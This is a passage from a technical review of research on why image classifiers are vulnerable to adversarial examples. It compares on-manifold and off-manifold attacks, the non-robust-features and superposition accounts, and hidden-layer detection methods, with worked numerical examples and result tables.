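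The restricted attacks give a similar result. Shamir and colleagues found that tangential attacks had to be 3.6 times as long as unrestricted ones on MNIST, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet. For a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, the expected factors are 7, 4.9 and 6.5. Again, only the CIFAR-10 network was unusually hard to attack along the manifold. The result supports the location claim for these estimated manifolds, but the dimpled manifold model also requires an especially steep slope perpendicular to the manifold, and only the CIFAR-10 result supports that.

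The tangential perturbations had recognisable content on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the tangential part of an attack that changed an 8 into a 2 darkened the strokes that closed the 8's loops. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changed a plane into a ship coloured the grass blue, like the sea. The estimated tangential directions therefore capture something meaningful about the images in these two datasets, despite the reconstruction errors. On ImageNet, the changes were too small to see because they were spread over so many pixels.

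### Attacks through a generator

Xiao and colleagues dispute the off-manifold account and report that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. They built two kinds of approximate on-manifold examples. The first, Gen-AE, uses a generative model that takes the class as an input. For an image x with label y, they find a latent code I(x), then search for a nearby code z that maximises the classifier's loss on the generated image G(z). As in Stutz and colleagues' latent attacks, they limit the distance between z and I(x), not the change in pixels.

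They compared the two attacks on networks with four kinds of training. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

| Dataset | Training | Clean images | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| MNIST | Against pixel attacks | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| MNIST | Against latent attacks | 98.6 | 2.1 | 96.8 |
| MNIST | Against both | 98.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
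| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Against pixel attacks | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Against latent attacks | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Against both | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | Against pixel attacks | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| ImageNet | Against latent attacks | 78.1 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| ImageNet | Against both | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

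For networks with ordinary training, the latent attack was stronger only on CIFAR-10, and by just two percentage points. The budgets are hard to compare because, on CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each pixel value by 8/255, while the latent attack could move the code by 0.1. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent budgets by the quality of the generated images. The table doesn't include accuracy on unperturbed reconstructions, so some of the errors may come from the generator's failure to reproduce the photograph.

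Training networks against pixel attacks gave little protection against latent attacks. Training against latent attacks gave none against pixel attacks, as Stutz and colleagues had found on artificial images. Training against both preserved most of the protection that each gave alone, which suggests that the two attacks exploit largely separate weaknesses.

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) had proposed this combined training in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a classifier on a generator's reconstructions of photographs instead of the originals, so they knew the manifold of the training images exactly, and the classifier still worked well on real photographs. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, also attribute gains in robustness to off-manifold examples and gains in generalisation to on-manifold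 ones. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, latent training improved clean accuracy on ImageNet but reduced it by 13 points on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the generated images were poor substitutes for photographs.

Diffusion models can make on-manifold attacks look more natural. In *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023) pass the image through a diffusion model before computing each gradient of the classifier's loss. This keeps the result close to the distribution the diffusion model has learned. Looking realistic is weak evidence that the result lies on the manifold, though, because people usually can't see ordinary pixel attacks either.

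### Attacks along principal components

The second kind of example, Eigen-AE, avoids the problem of different budgets. Xiao and colleagues compute the principal components of each class and restrict an ordinary L2 attack to the components with the most variance. For comparison, they run the same attack on the components with the least variance. Both attacks use the same budget and the same number of components.

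An attack along the top 500 components reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 12 per cent, while one along the bottom 500 reduced it to 22 per cent. An unrestricted attack reduced it to about 5 per cent. The attack was therefore more effective along the 500 directions in which the data vary most than along the 500 in which they hardly vary.

The top 500 components only loosely approximate the manifold. They outnumber its dimensions by about 19 to 1 even by Pope and colleagues' highest estimate, and many images in the flat space they span would not look natural. The bottom 500 do not represent all the off-manifold directions either, because the comparison leaves out the 2,072 components in between.

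Xiao and colleagues' results for an adversarially trained network are hard to interpret. They report accuracies of 58.74 per cent against attacks on the bottom 1,000 components and 66.43 per cent against attacks on the top 1,000. This would make the bottom components more useful to the attacker, the opposite of their conclusion, so they may have swapped the labels. Both accuracies are also below the 73.22 per cent they report for an unrestricted attack, although a restricted attack should not be stronger than an unrestricted one with the same budget.

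Shamir and colleagues compare a few tangential directions with all the remaining ones, while Eigen-AE compares equal numbers of directions, so their results conflict less than they appear to. If the autoencoder results are recalculated per direction, the average squared slope of the output is about 3.8 times as large along a tangential direction as along a normal one on MNIST, and about 1.4 times as large on ImageNet. The normal directions still dominate the attacks on these datasets because they outnumber the tangential ones by about 48 to 1 and 41 to 1, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the average squared slope along a tangential direction is only about three-quarters of that along a normal one, so the disagreement with Eigen-AE remains, though the components that Eigen-AE leaves out might account for it.

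Xiao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why training against pixel attacks neglects the manifold. In their model, each class has a normal distribution, and L sets the penalty the attacker pays for large perturbations. If the data have variance λ in some direction, adversarial training multiplies the variance that the classifier learns by

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ))

The factor is 1.87 in a low-variance direction where 1/(Lλ) is 0.5, but 1.01 in a direction with 100 times the variance. Adversarial training therefore mainly makes the classifier more robust to changes in directions where the data vary little. Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, whereas training against latent attacks increased the largest variances.

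The loss in this model is the negative logarithm of the data's density. If the data have no variance in some direction, even a tiny step in that direction makes the loss infinite, whether or not it changes the label. The theorems therefore describe how improbable a perturbed input is under the model, not how often the classifier is wrong.

### Low and high likelihoods

Researchers can also estimate density on real images by fitting a generative model that assigns each image a likelihood. *PixelDefend* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2017) did this and found that adversarial examples lie in regions of low probability. Xiao and colleagues count this among the evidence for the off-manifold view. The result supports the claim that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, at least in the sense of low density, but it gives less support to the claim that this is why they fool classifiers, because harmless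 random noise also makes an image less probable.

A high likelihood does not show that an image is natural. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, nearly all points lie about 55 units from the centre. The density at the centre is e^1,536 times as high as at a typical point, yet random samples almost never fall near it. Moving a typical point 5 units towards the centre increases the logarithm of its density by about 265, even though almost no samples lie that close to the centre.

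Trained image models have a similar problem. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own images. Likelihood therefore can't be used to measure distance from the manifold, and an attack could move an image off the manifold without reducing its likelihood.

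### Networks trained to be robust

The geometry of attacks also depends on how the network was trained. Srinivas and colleagues describe it with a ratio that compares a network's sensitivity to normal noise with its sensitivity to all noise. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the input. A small perturbation u changes the output by about g · u. If u is random, with variance σ² in each coordinate, the average squared change is σ²‖g‖². If one first removes the tangential part of u, it is σ²‖g_normal‖². The ratio is therefore

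‖g_normal‖² / ‖g‖²

This is also the fraction of a small L2 attack's squared length that is normal to the manifold, because such an attack follows the gradient. So if a network becomes less sensitive to noise normal to the manifold, relative to its overall sensitivity, attacks on it will point more along the manifold.

Robust training should have this effect even though it treats all directions alike. One such method adds a penalty proportional to ‖g‖² to the ordinary loss, and by Pythagoras this penalty splits into a tangential part and a normal part. Some tangential slope is necessary to tell the classes apart, so reducing it too far raises the ordinary loss. The penalty can shrink the normal part without this tradeoff, because the data don't vary in normal directions. Weight decay had a similar effect in the earlier linear classifier.

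Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and used an autoencoder to estimate the directions tangent to the data manifold. They then added random noise either along the manifold or perpendicular to it and measured how much the networks' output changed. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to perpendicular noise. With stronger robust training, sensitivity to perpendicular noise fell steadily while sensitivity to noise along the manifold stayed roughly constant, until the networks were more sensitive to noise along the manifold. This happened with gradient penalties, with training that averages over noisy inputs, and with adversarial training.

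The starting point in Srinivas and colleagues' experiment agrees with the CIFAR-10 measurements by Shamir and colleagues. Their description of a "fixed size" suggests that both kinds of noise had the same length. If so, the average normal direction affects the output of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network more than the average tangential direction does. This is better evidence for the dimpled manifold model than perpendicular attacks are, because it doesn't depend on there being more normal directions than tangential ones.

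The change during robust training also matches a prediction of the model. Shamir and colleagues expected adversarial training to deepen the dimples, which would increase the distance to the boundary off the manifold but hardly change it along the manifold. The gradient would then have a larger tangential part. Fawzi and colleagues' results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network are consistent with this prediction.

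An attack on a robust network is also more likely to produce visible features of the target class. Srinivas and colleagues used a measure of visual similarity to compare networks' gradients with the density direction from a diffusion model. The similarity rose with the strength of robust training up to an intermediate level, then fell.

Beyond the peak, the networks also became less sensitive along the manifold, and their accuracy dropped sharply. A classifier has to respond to changes along the manifold that can turn one class into another, but it can ignore others, such as a change of background behind a cat. Srinivas and colleagues tested this distinction by adding an irrelevant letter "A" to MNIST images. An ordinary network was already more sensitive to noise on the digit than to noise on the letter, and adversarial training made the difference much larger.

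## Experiments on what the network has learned about each class

The direction of an attack doesn't show whether the network responds to it because of an accident of training or because it learned patterns that distinguish the classes in natural images.

### Learning from mislabelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker changes every image, within the budget, to make y · f(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards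 anything that predicts the label, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features.

To find out how well a network can learn from non-robust features alone, they took a trained network and chose a target class for each training image. They perturbed the image so that the network assigned it to the target class, then gave it that class as its label. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which has fewer and broader classes than ImageNet.

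| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed targets are the harder test because they give every image in a class the same wrong label, such as "dog" for every cat. A network that learned from the visible content would get almost every test image wrong. The new network must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for natural images.

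Visible features offer a simpler explanation for part of the accuracy with random targets. An attack towards "dog" may add faint traces of visible dog features, and *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that such traces can account for at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88 per cent. They explain the results with fixed targets poorly, because the image's original content is much stronger and points to the wrong class.

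Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of that design. This is what one would expect if attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also describes an experiment with images built to keep mainly what an adversarially trained network detects. The researchers started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a given training image. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with substantial robustness. When the researchers built the images with an ordinary network instead, training on them gave good accuracy but almost no robustness. Robustness therefore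 depends on the training images as well as the training method. However, the images built with the adversarially trained network came from gradient descent on pixels, so they may also vary in directions that photographs don't.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples carry no such information. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others. Ilyas and colleagues report that these perturbations can't be used to train a good classifier, and they accept that adversarial examples can have sources other than non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights.

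Both kinds exist, but the mixture that ordinary attacks find is still an open question. The relabelling experiment used ordinary attacks, so their perturbations must contain a good deal of class information. However, its accuracy figures don't measure how much of each perturbation's effect comes from that information, and a perturbation could combine a real pattern with a bug.

Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelling result without appealing to features. Suppose that, as in their dimpled manifold model, the decision boundary passes a distance ε below each cat and ε above each picture of guacamole. A confident attack moves the cats down by 2ε and the guacamole up by 2ε. The new network learns to label the lowered cats as guacamole, so its boundary must pass above them. If it passes ε above them, it is ε below the original cats, where the first network's boundary was. The new network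 then labels clean cats correctly, even though its training data contained no cats labelled "cat".

The weak step in Shamir and colleagues' explanation is its assumption about the height of the new boundary. A boundary 3ε above the lowered cats would fit the altered training images equally well but mislabel every clean cat. The explanation therefore requires dimples of about the same depth in both networks, which is plausible if training always favours shallow ones. Shamir and colleagues don't claim that their explanation contradicts the one based on features.

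### A real pattern can still lead off the manifold

A linear classifier with two inputs shows how the two accounts can be compatible. Suppose class A is centred on (1, 0.01) and class B on (−1, −0.01), and that both classes have a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first input and 0.002 in the second. Either input alone separates the classes almost perfectly. The best classifier multiplies the first input by 25 and the second by 2,500, so the two inputs contribute equally to a typical score.

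An attacker can change the label of a typical point in class A by lowering its second input by slightly more than 0.02, from 0.01 to about −0.01. That value is normal for class B, and the unchanged first input is normal for class A, but the combination is ten standard deviations from the centre of either class. The attack exploits a pattern that is informative in natural data, and it also moves the point out of the region where natural data lie.

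If one attacks such points towards random targets and relabels them, a new linear classifier trained on them will learn to use the second input and will classify clean points well, as in the experiment. Now suppose that the second input is always zero in natural data and that the first classifier has a large weight on it left over from initialization. The new classifier would again learn to use the second input, but it would do no better than chance on clean points. This may not hold for a non-linear network, which could bend its boundary as Shamir and colleagues propose. Still, the relabelling experiment supports versions of the causal claim in which the network learned its off-manifold sensitivity from the data, such as boundary tilting, more than versions that attribute this sensitivity to leftover weights.

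Ilyas and colleagues' theory supports the same conclusion. They model two classes as normal distributions and show that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the data's own measure, which counts a small step along a low-variance direction as a large one. They also derive the formula that Xiao and colleagues later used, in which adversarial training mainly reduces sensitivity along low-variance directions.

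### The set of inputs a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues study everything that a network confidently assigns to a class, whether or not it resembles a natural image. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold and define it as

{x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > p₀}

where D is the ambient dimension, p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c for the image x, and the threshold p₀ is usually 0.9.

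To draw a sample from the set, they start with noise, with pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They change the image in the direction that most increases the logarithm of p(c | x), reset any value outside that range, and repeat until the probability passes the threshold. Then they estimate the dimension of up to a million such samples in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D along the samples' principal components:

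(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

If k components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is k. It depends heavily on the largest variances. When one component holds 90 per cent of the variance and 100 others share the remainder, the ratio is only 1.2.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sample to its closest and second-closest neighbours. On a d-dimensional manifold, the share of samples for which r₂/r₁ is below μ should be

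1 − μ^(−d)

so d can be read from how fast this share rises with μ. For d = 20, half the ratios are below 1.035. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so the large values in the table are lower bounds.

| Network | Ambient dimension | Participation ratio: network's samples | Participation ratio: natural images | Two-nearest-neighbour: network's samples | Two-nearest-neighbour: natural images |
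|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard Wide ResNet | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 | at least 412 | 21 to 23 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |

CLIP matches images with text, so its perceptual manifold for a caption is the set of images whose similarity to that caption is at least 0.6. Photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a vague caption, and noise scores about 0.25. Images sampled from the manifold for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, and the manifold for a caption of random letters had about the same dimension.

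Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250 and a two-nearest-neighbour estimate of about 150. The squared distance from the starting noise to the sample rose from near zero to about 600. Salvatore and colleagues found the same trends on ImageNet. They plot both trends but give no correlation coefficients.

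They argue that a set with so many dimensions nearly fills the space, so every image lies close to every class. They conclude that a network can be robust only if its perceptual manifolds have about as few dimensions as people's.

### How the starting noise affects the estimates

If a classifier's output varies continuously, its perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions in the topological sense, whether the network is robust or fragile. This is because a small enough change to an image can't lower the probability from above 0.9 to below it, so every point of the manifold has a small neighbourhood of valid images that also belong to it. The reported figures measure how widely the samples spread, and can't by themselves establish how much of the space the manifold fills.

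The same argument applies to human vision, since people still see a cat when very faint noise is added to a photograph of one. The comparison of spreads is still meaningful, though, because adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel of CIFAR-10 photographs would raise a participation ratio of 10 only to about 11.

A more serious problem comes from the sampling method. If gradient ascent reaches the threshold after a very short move, the sample is still almost the random image from which it started, and a collection of such samples inherits the spread of the noise. The participation ratio of N samples of pure noise is about

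D / (1 + D/N)

With a million samples and 3,072 dimensions, this is 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the standard CIFAR-10 network. For full-size images it is about 130,800, close to the figures for ResNet-50 and CLIP. The two-nearest-neighbour results show the same pattern. If we treat the squared distances between noise images as normally distributed, a million images should give an estimate of roughly 480 in 3,072 dimensions and 3,500 in 150,528. The reported lower bounds are 500 and 3,450.

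The result probably depends heavily on the starting point. If one started from photographs of trucks and moved each just far enough for a standard network to classify it confidently as a cat, the samples would keep a participation ratio of about 10, because moves within the usual attack budget are tiny compared with the differences between photographs. Yet these samples would belong to the same perceptual manifold for which Salvatore and colleagues report a value of 3,060.

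Part of the link between dimension and distance also comes from the sampling method, because samples that stop near their starting points have both a short distance and a wide spread. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement starting from natural images instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter and correlated strongly with those from noise, which supports their use of distance as a measure of vulnerability. But this check doesn't cover the dimension estimates.

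These objections are based on reasoning about the method rather than on experiments. The paper is a March 2026 preprint, and nobody appears to have published a response to it yet.

The results for robust networks are harder to attribute to the noise. Moving the samples a long way doesn't by itself reduce their spread, since moving them all by the same amount would leave it unchanged. Gradient ascent must have removed most of the noise's independent variation to reach a participation ratio of 250. In one network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, it produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, whose classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. But the main directions of variation in the robust networks' samples matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

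Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features alone can't explain why a robust network's whole perceptual manifold contracts. But the contraction may be a consequence of robustness, regardless of what made the ordinary network fragile. If small changes to an image can't make the network confidently classify it as a horse, gradient ascent has to make large changes, and few patterns may still work. The correlation across networks doesn't establish whether high dimension causes vulnerability or both result from the same training.

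The clearest evidence for the off-manifold account is that, for any class, there are images of almost pure noise that standard networks confidently assign to it. This shows that the networks' decisions are arbitrary far from natural images, but the attacks at issue start from photographs and change them only slightly.

### Features that share space

Another explanation concerns how a network stores features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Let the hidden state be h = Σaᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1. Projecting h onto the direction of feature j gives

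vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features and is called interference. A natural input activates few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can instead change many features slightly, choosing each sign so that the effects add up. For 100 features with random directions in 20 dimensions, the overlaps vⱼ · vᵢ average about 0.18 in size. Changing the other 99 features by 0.1 each can then shift the reading for feature j by about 1.8. This is the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, with features in place of pixels.

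In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this idea in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and reconstructs them. The network uses more superposition when features are sparser, meaning more often zero. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, though Gorton and Lewis expect this to weaken the trend. Adversarial training reduced superposition and roughly halved the average interference.

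Gorton and Lewis had no way to set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so for ImageNet they tested only whether robust training changes it. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions in a long learned list, on ResNet-18 networks with four levels of robustness. The more robust the network, the lower the reconstruction error for a given number of active directions. They interpret this as less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks discard fine detail, which would make their activations simpler to reconstruct.

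Attacks also activated more of these learned features. In the last group of layers, the average number rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under projected gradient descent. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues raised it only to 128, so not all attacks activate many extra features. The comparison did not include a baseline of random noise of the same size.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which they could recompute the true label after every attack. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network must pass k classes through m hidden dimensions. The L2 perturbation that most raises class k′ relative to class j is proportional to

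Wᵀ(w_k′ − w_j)

where W is the matrix that maps inputs to the hidden layer and w_c is the direction from which the network reads class c. Attacks found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. That agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which such an attack would follow in any linear network.

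In their more informative control, with m equal to k, the network gave each class a direction perpendicular to the others, and 1,000 attempts at each attack budget produced no adversarial examples. With m fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes. Superposition could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. Strong correlations among the inputs made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way, and 98 per cent transferred.

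Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores, and varied its width to control the amount of superposition. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than its source and target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some correlation is unavoidable with two dimensions, because two numbers determine all ten scores. The network with two dimensions was also only 59 per cent accurate on clean images, compared with 89 per cent for the one with ten.

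Stronger weight decay had a similar effect in transformers without a narrow layer, reducing the number of components needed to explain 95 per cent of the hidden variance from 29 to 6 and raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. These results suggest that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerability. The correlation describes the pattern of an attack's effects rather than how small a perturbation the attack needs, so this does not necessarily contradict the benefit of weight decay for leftover weights.

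They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. They also expect attacks on superposed features to generally lie off the manifold, because natural inputs don't activate features in the combinations that interfere most. This resembles the two-input classifier above, where each value was ordinary and only the combination was unnatural. In their control, the network with m equal to k, attacks could also produce combinations that the sparse training data rarely contain, but errors appeared only when the network had too few dimensions to keep the classes apart.

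## Measurements of where attacked inputs land in the hidden layers

If attacks work by activating features in combinations that natural inputs don't produce, attacked images should have unusual hidden states. But a layer can amplify a displacement off the data manifold, discard it, or turn it into a movement towards another class.

### One perturbation through two layers

Suppose an input has four coordinates and natural inputs vary only in the first, which is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. The other three are always zero. The first layer has two units:

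h₁ = x₁ + 10x₂ and h₂ = 10x₃

The second layer has one unit, z = h₁, and the network predicts class A if z is positive.

An attacker changes the input (1, 0, 0, 0) to (1, −0.2, 0.1, 0.1). This perturbation has a length of 0.24 and is perpendicular to the data manifold. It moves the first layer's hidden state from (1, 0) to (−1, 1). The change in x₄ has no effect because no unit uses it. The first layer multiplies the change in x₃ by ten, which puts the hidden state at a distance of 1 from the line h₂ = 0, where all natural hidden states lie. The change in x₂ moves the hidden state parallel to that line, from class A to class B. The second layer then drops h₂ and outputs −1, as it would for a natural input of class B.

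The attacked input is therefore unusual in its pixels and in the first layer but ordinary in the second. The change in x₃ causes everything unusual about the first layer's hidden state, but the error comes from x₂ alone.

A linear layer W turns a perturbation δ into Wδ_tangential + Wδ_normal, and these two parts need not stay at right angles. A non-linear network behaves the same way for small perturbations, with its matrix of derivatives in place of W. If a layer has 512 units and the image has 3,072 coordinates, at least 2,560 independent directions in pixel space have no first-order effect on that layer.

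### Density in the last hidden layer

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold and looked for signs of this in the last hidden layer. They estimated how densely training images surround a hidden state φ(x) with the sum

Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

over the training images xᵢ of the class that the network predicts for x. The bandwidth σ sets how far the influence of each training image extends.

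They also measured the density for images with random noise of about the same size as the attack, a baseline that many measurements in pixel space lack. If attacks and noise had the same effect, the attacked image would have the lower density about half the time. The table gives the percentages they found. The basic iterative method repeats the fast gradient sign step, and the last two attacks change a limited number of pixels by large amounts.

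| Attack | Average L2 length, CIFAR-10 | Lower density than the original, CIFAR-10 | Lower density than the noisy image, CIFAR-10 | Lower density than the noisy image, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 2.74 | 70.1% | 69.6% | 90.0% |
| Basic iterative, stopping at the first error | 0.48 | 76.4% | 76.8% | 98.7% |
| Basic iterative, continuing well past it | 2.14 | 98.8% | 99.1% | 86.7% |
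| Saliency map | 3.45 | 91.5% | 89.6% | 96.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.70 | 92.4% | 90.4% | 97.5% |

Attacks moved hidden states into sparser regions more often than noise did. On CIFAR-10, only the attack that stops at the first misclassification had an L2 length below 1.74, the maximum under the usual budget, and its effect was among the weaker ones.

A hidden state can have a low density and still lie in the region of natural images. An image that has barely crossed the decision boundary, for example, may lie in the gap between two classes, where ambiguous natural images also fall. Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits during an attack. The density for the original class fell while the density for the wrong class rose, and the two densities usually crossed near the point where the label changed.

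The gap can't explain why the attack that continues well past the boundary almost always lowered the density on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that this attack overshoots, strengthening the wrong class's features beyond the levels found in natural images. Feinman and colleagues' second measurement fits this explanation. They estimated the network's uncertainty by randomly switching off units and recording how much the output varied. Only 4 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images from this attack had higher uncertainty than the originals, compared with at least 74.7 per cent for the other attacks.

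One detector combined density and uncertainty into a single score. Its overall AUC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean or noisy one, was 92.6 per cent on MNIST, 85.5 on CIFAR-10 and 90.2 on SVHN. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The attacks in this test were not designed to keep the density high. Carlini and Wagner later included the density in the attack's objective, which made the resulting images much harder to detect.

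### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured the local intrinsic dimensionality of hidden states, or how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. They estimated it from the distances r₁, …, r_k to the k nearest normal hidden states:

−1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k)]

For example, suppose the four nearest normal hidden states are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing each distance by the largest and taking logarithms gives −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their average is −0.59, and the estimate is the negative reciprocal of this, 1.7. If the point moves a distance of 4 at right angles to a flat surface that contains it and its neighbours, the distances become 4.12, 4.47, 5 and 5.66 by Pythagoras. These distances are more alike, so the estimate rises to 5.9.

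Ma and colleagues expected higher values for adversarial examples because an attack can use every direction in the input space and because an adversarial example's neighbours may come from several class manifolds. The example above suggests a simpler reason: moving a point off a surface raises the estimate even if all its neighbours lie on that surface. A high value therefore does not necessarily mean that the point belongs to a high-dimensional "adversarial subspace".

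They computed the estimate at every stage of a convolutional network, using the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours among 100 random normal images, and trained a simple classifier on the results. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 82.4 per cent for the fast gradient sign method, 82.5 for the iterative attack that stops at the first error, 99.8 for the version that continues after it, 95.9 for the saliency map attack and 98.9 for an L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The AUCs on MNIST and SVHN ranged from 87.6 to 99.8 per cent. The clean examples again included noisy images with perturbations the same size as those of the attacks.

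For the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the estimates for attacked and normal images began to differ only in the fully connected layers near the end of the network. The difference was greatest at the softmax output, which contains the class probabilities.

At the softmax output, the estimate may mostly measure the network's confidence. A sample of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten from each class. If the network classifies a clean image confidently, about ten of its 20 nearest neighbours share its class and are perhaps 0.01 away, while the other ten are about 1.41 away. The estimate is then about 0.4. If an attacked image's probability is split equally between two classes, about 20 neighbours are all roughly 0.71 away, and the estimate becomes very large. A confident attack would have an output like that of a clean image of the wrong class, so its estimate would be low again.

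### Confident attacks and transferred attacks

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested attacks at different levels of confidence, meaning the margin by which the wrong class must beat the others. They trained a separate detector for each attack and margin. The table shows their results for the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.

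| Required margin | AUC | Attacked images detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 65.4% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 43.2% |
| 30 | 82.9% | 43.3% |
| 40 | 82.9% | 40.4% |

The decline would be expected if local dimensionality partly measures low confidence. But an AUC of 83 per cent is still far above chance, so confident attacks also tend to have unusual hidden states, although these overlap more with the hidden states of normal images than those of less confident attacks do.

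When Lu and colleagues trained one detector on all five margins, its AUC for attacks with a margin of zero fell from 99.1 to 84.2 per cent. This suggests that confident and unconfident attacks don't share a single pattern across the layers. Ma and colleagues ran an iterative attack well past the boundary, and their detector separated it almost perfectly even though such attacks are usually confident. Overshoot might explain this too, since a trained detector can use abnormally low estimates as well as high ones.

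An attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes produced examples that were harder to detect, even with a margin of zero. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on this attack found 43 or 65 per cent of its examples, depending on how the attack chose among successful perturbations.

Lu and colleagues also computed attacks on one network and applied them to another. Some of their low detection rates are uninformative because the attacks rarely worked. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged only 1 per cent of transferred Carlini–Wagner examples made with a margin of zero, but the second network classified 96 per cent of them correctly. The MNIST results are more informative. With a margin of 40, the attack that penalises absolute changes fooled the second network on 98 per cent of images, and about 68 per cent both fooled it and escaped detection.

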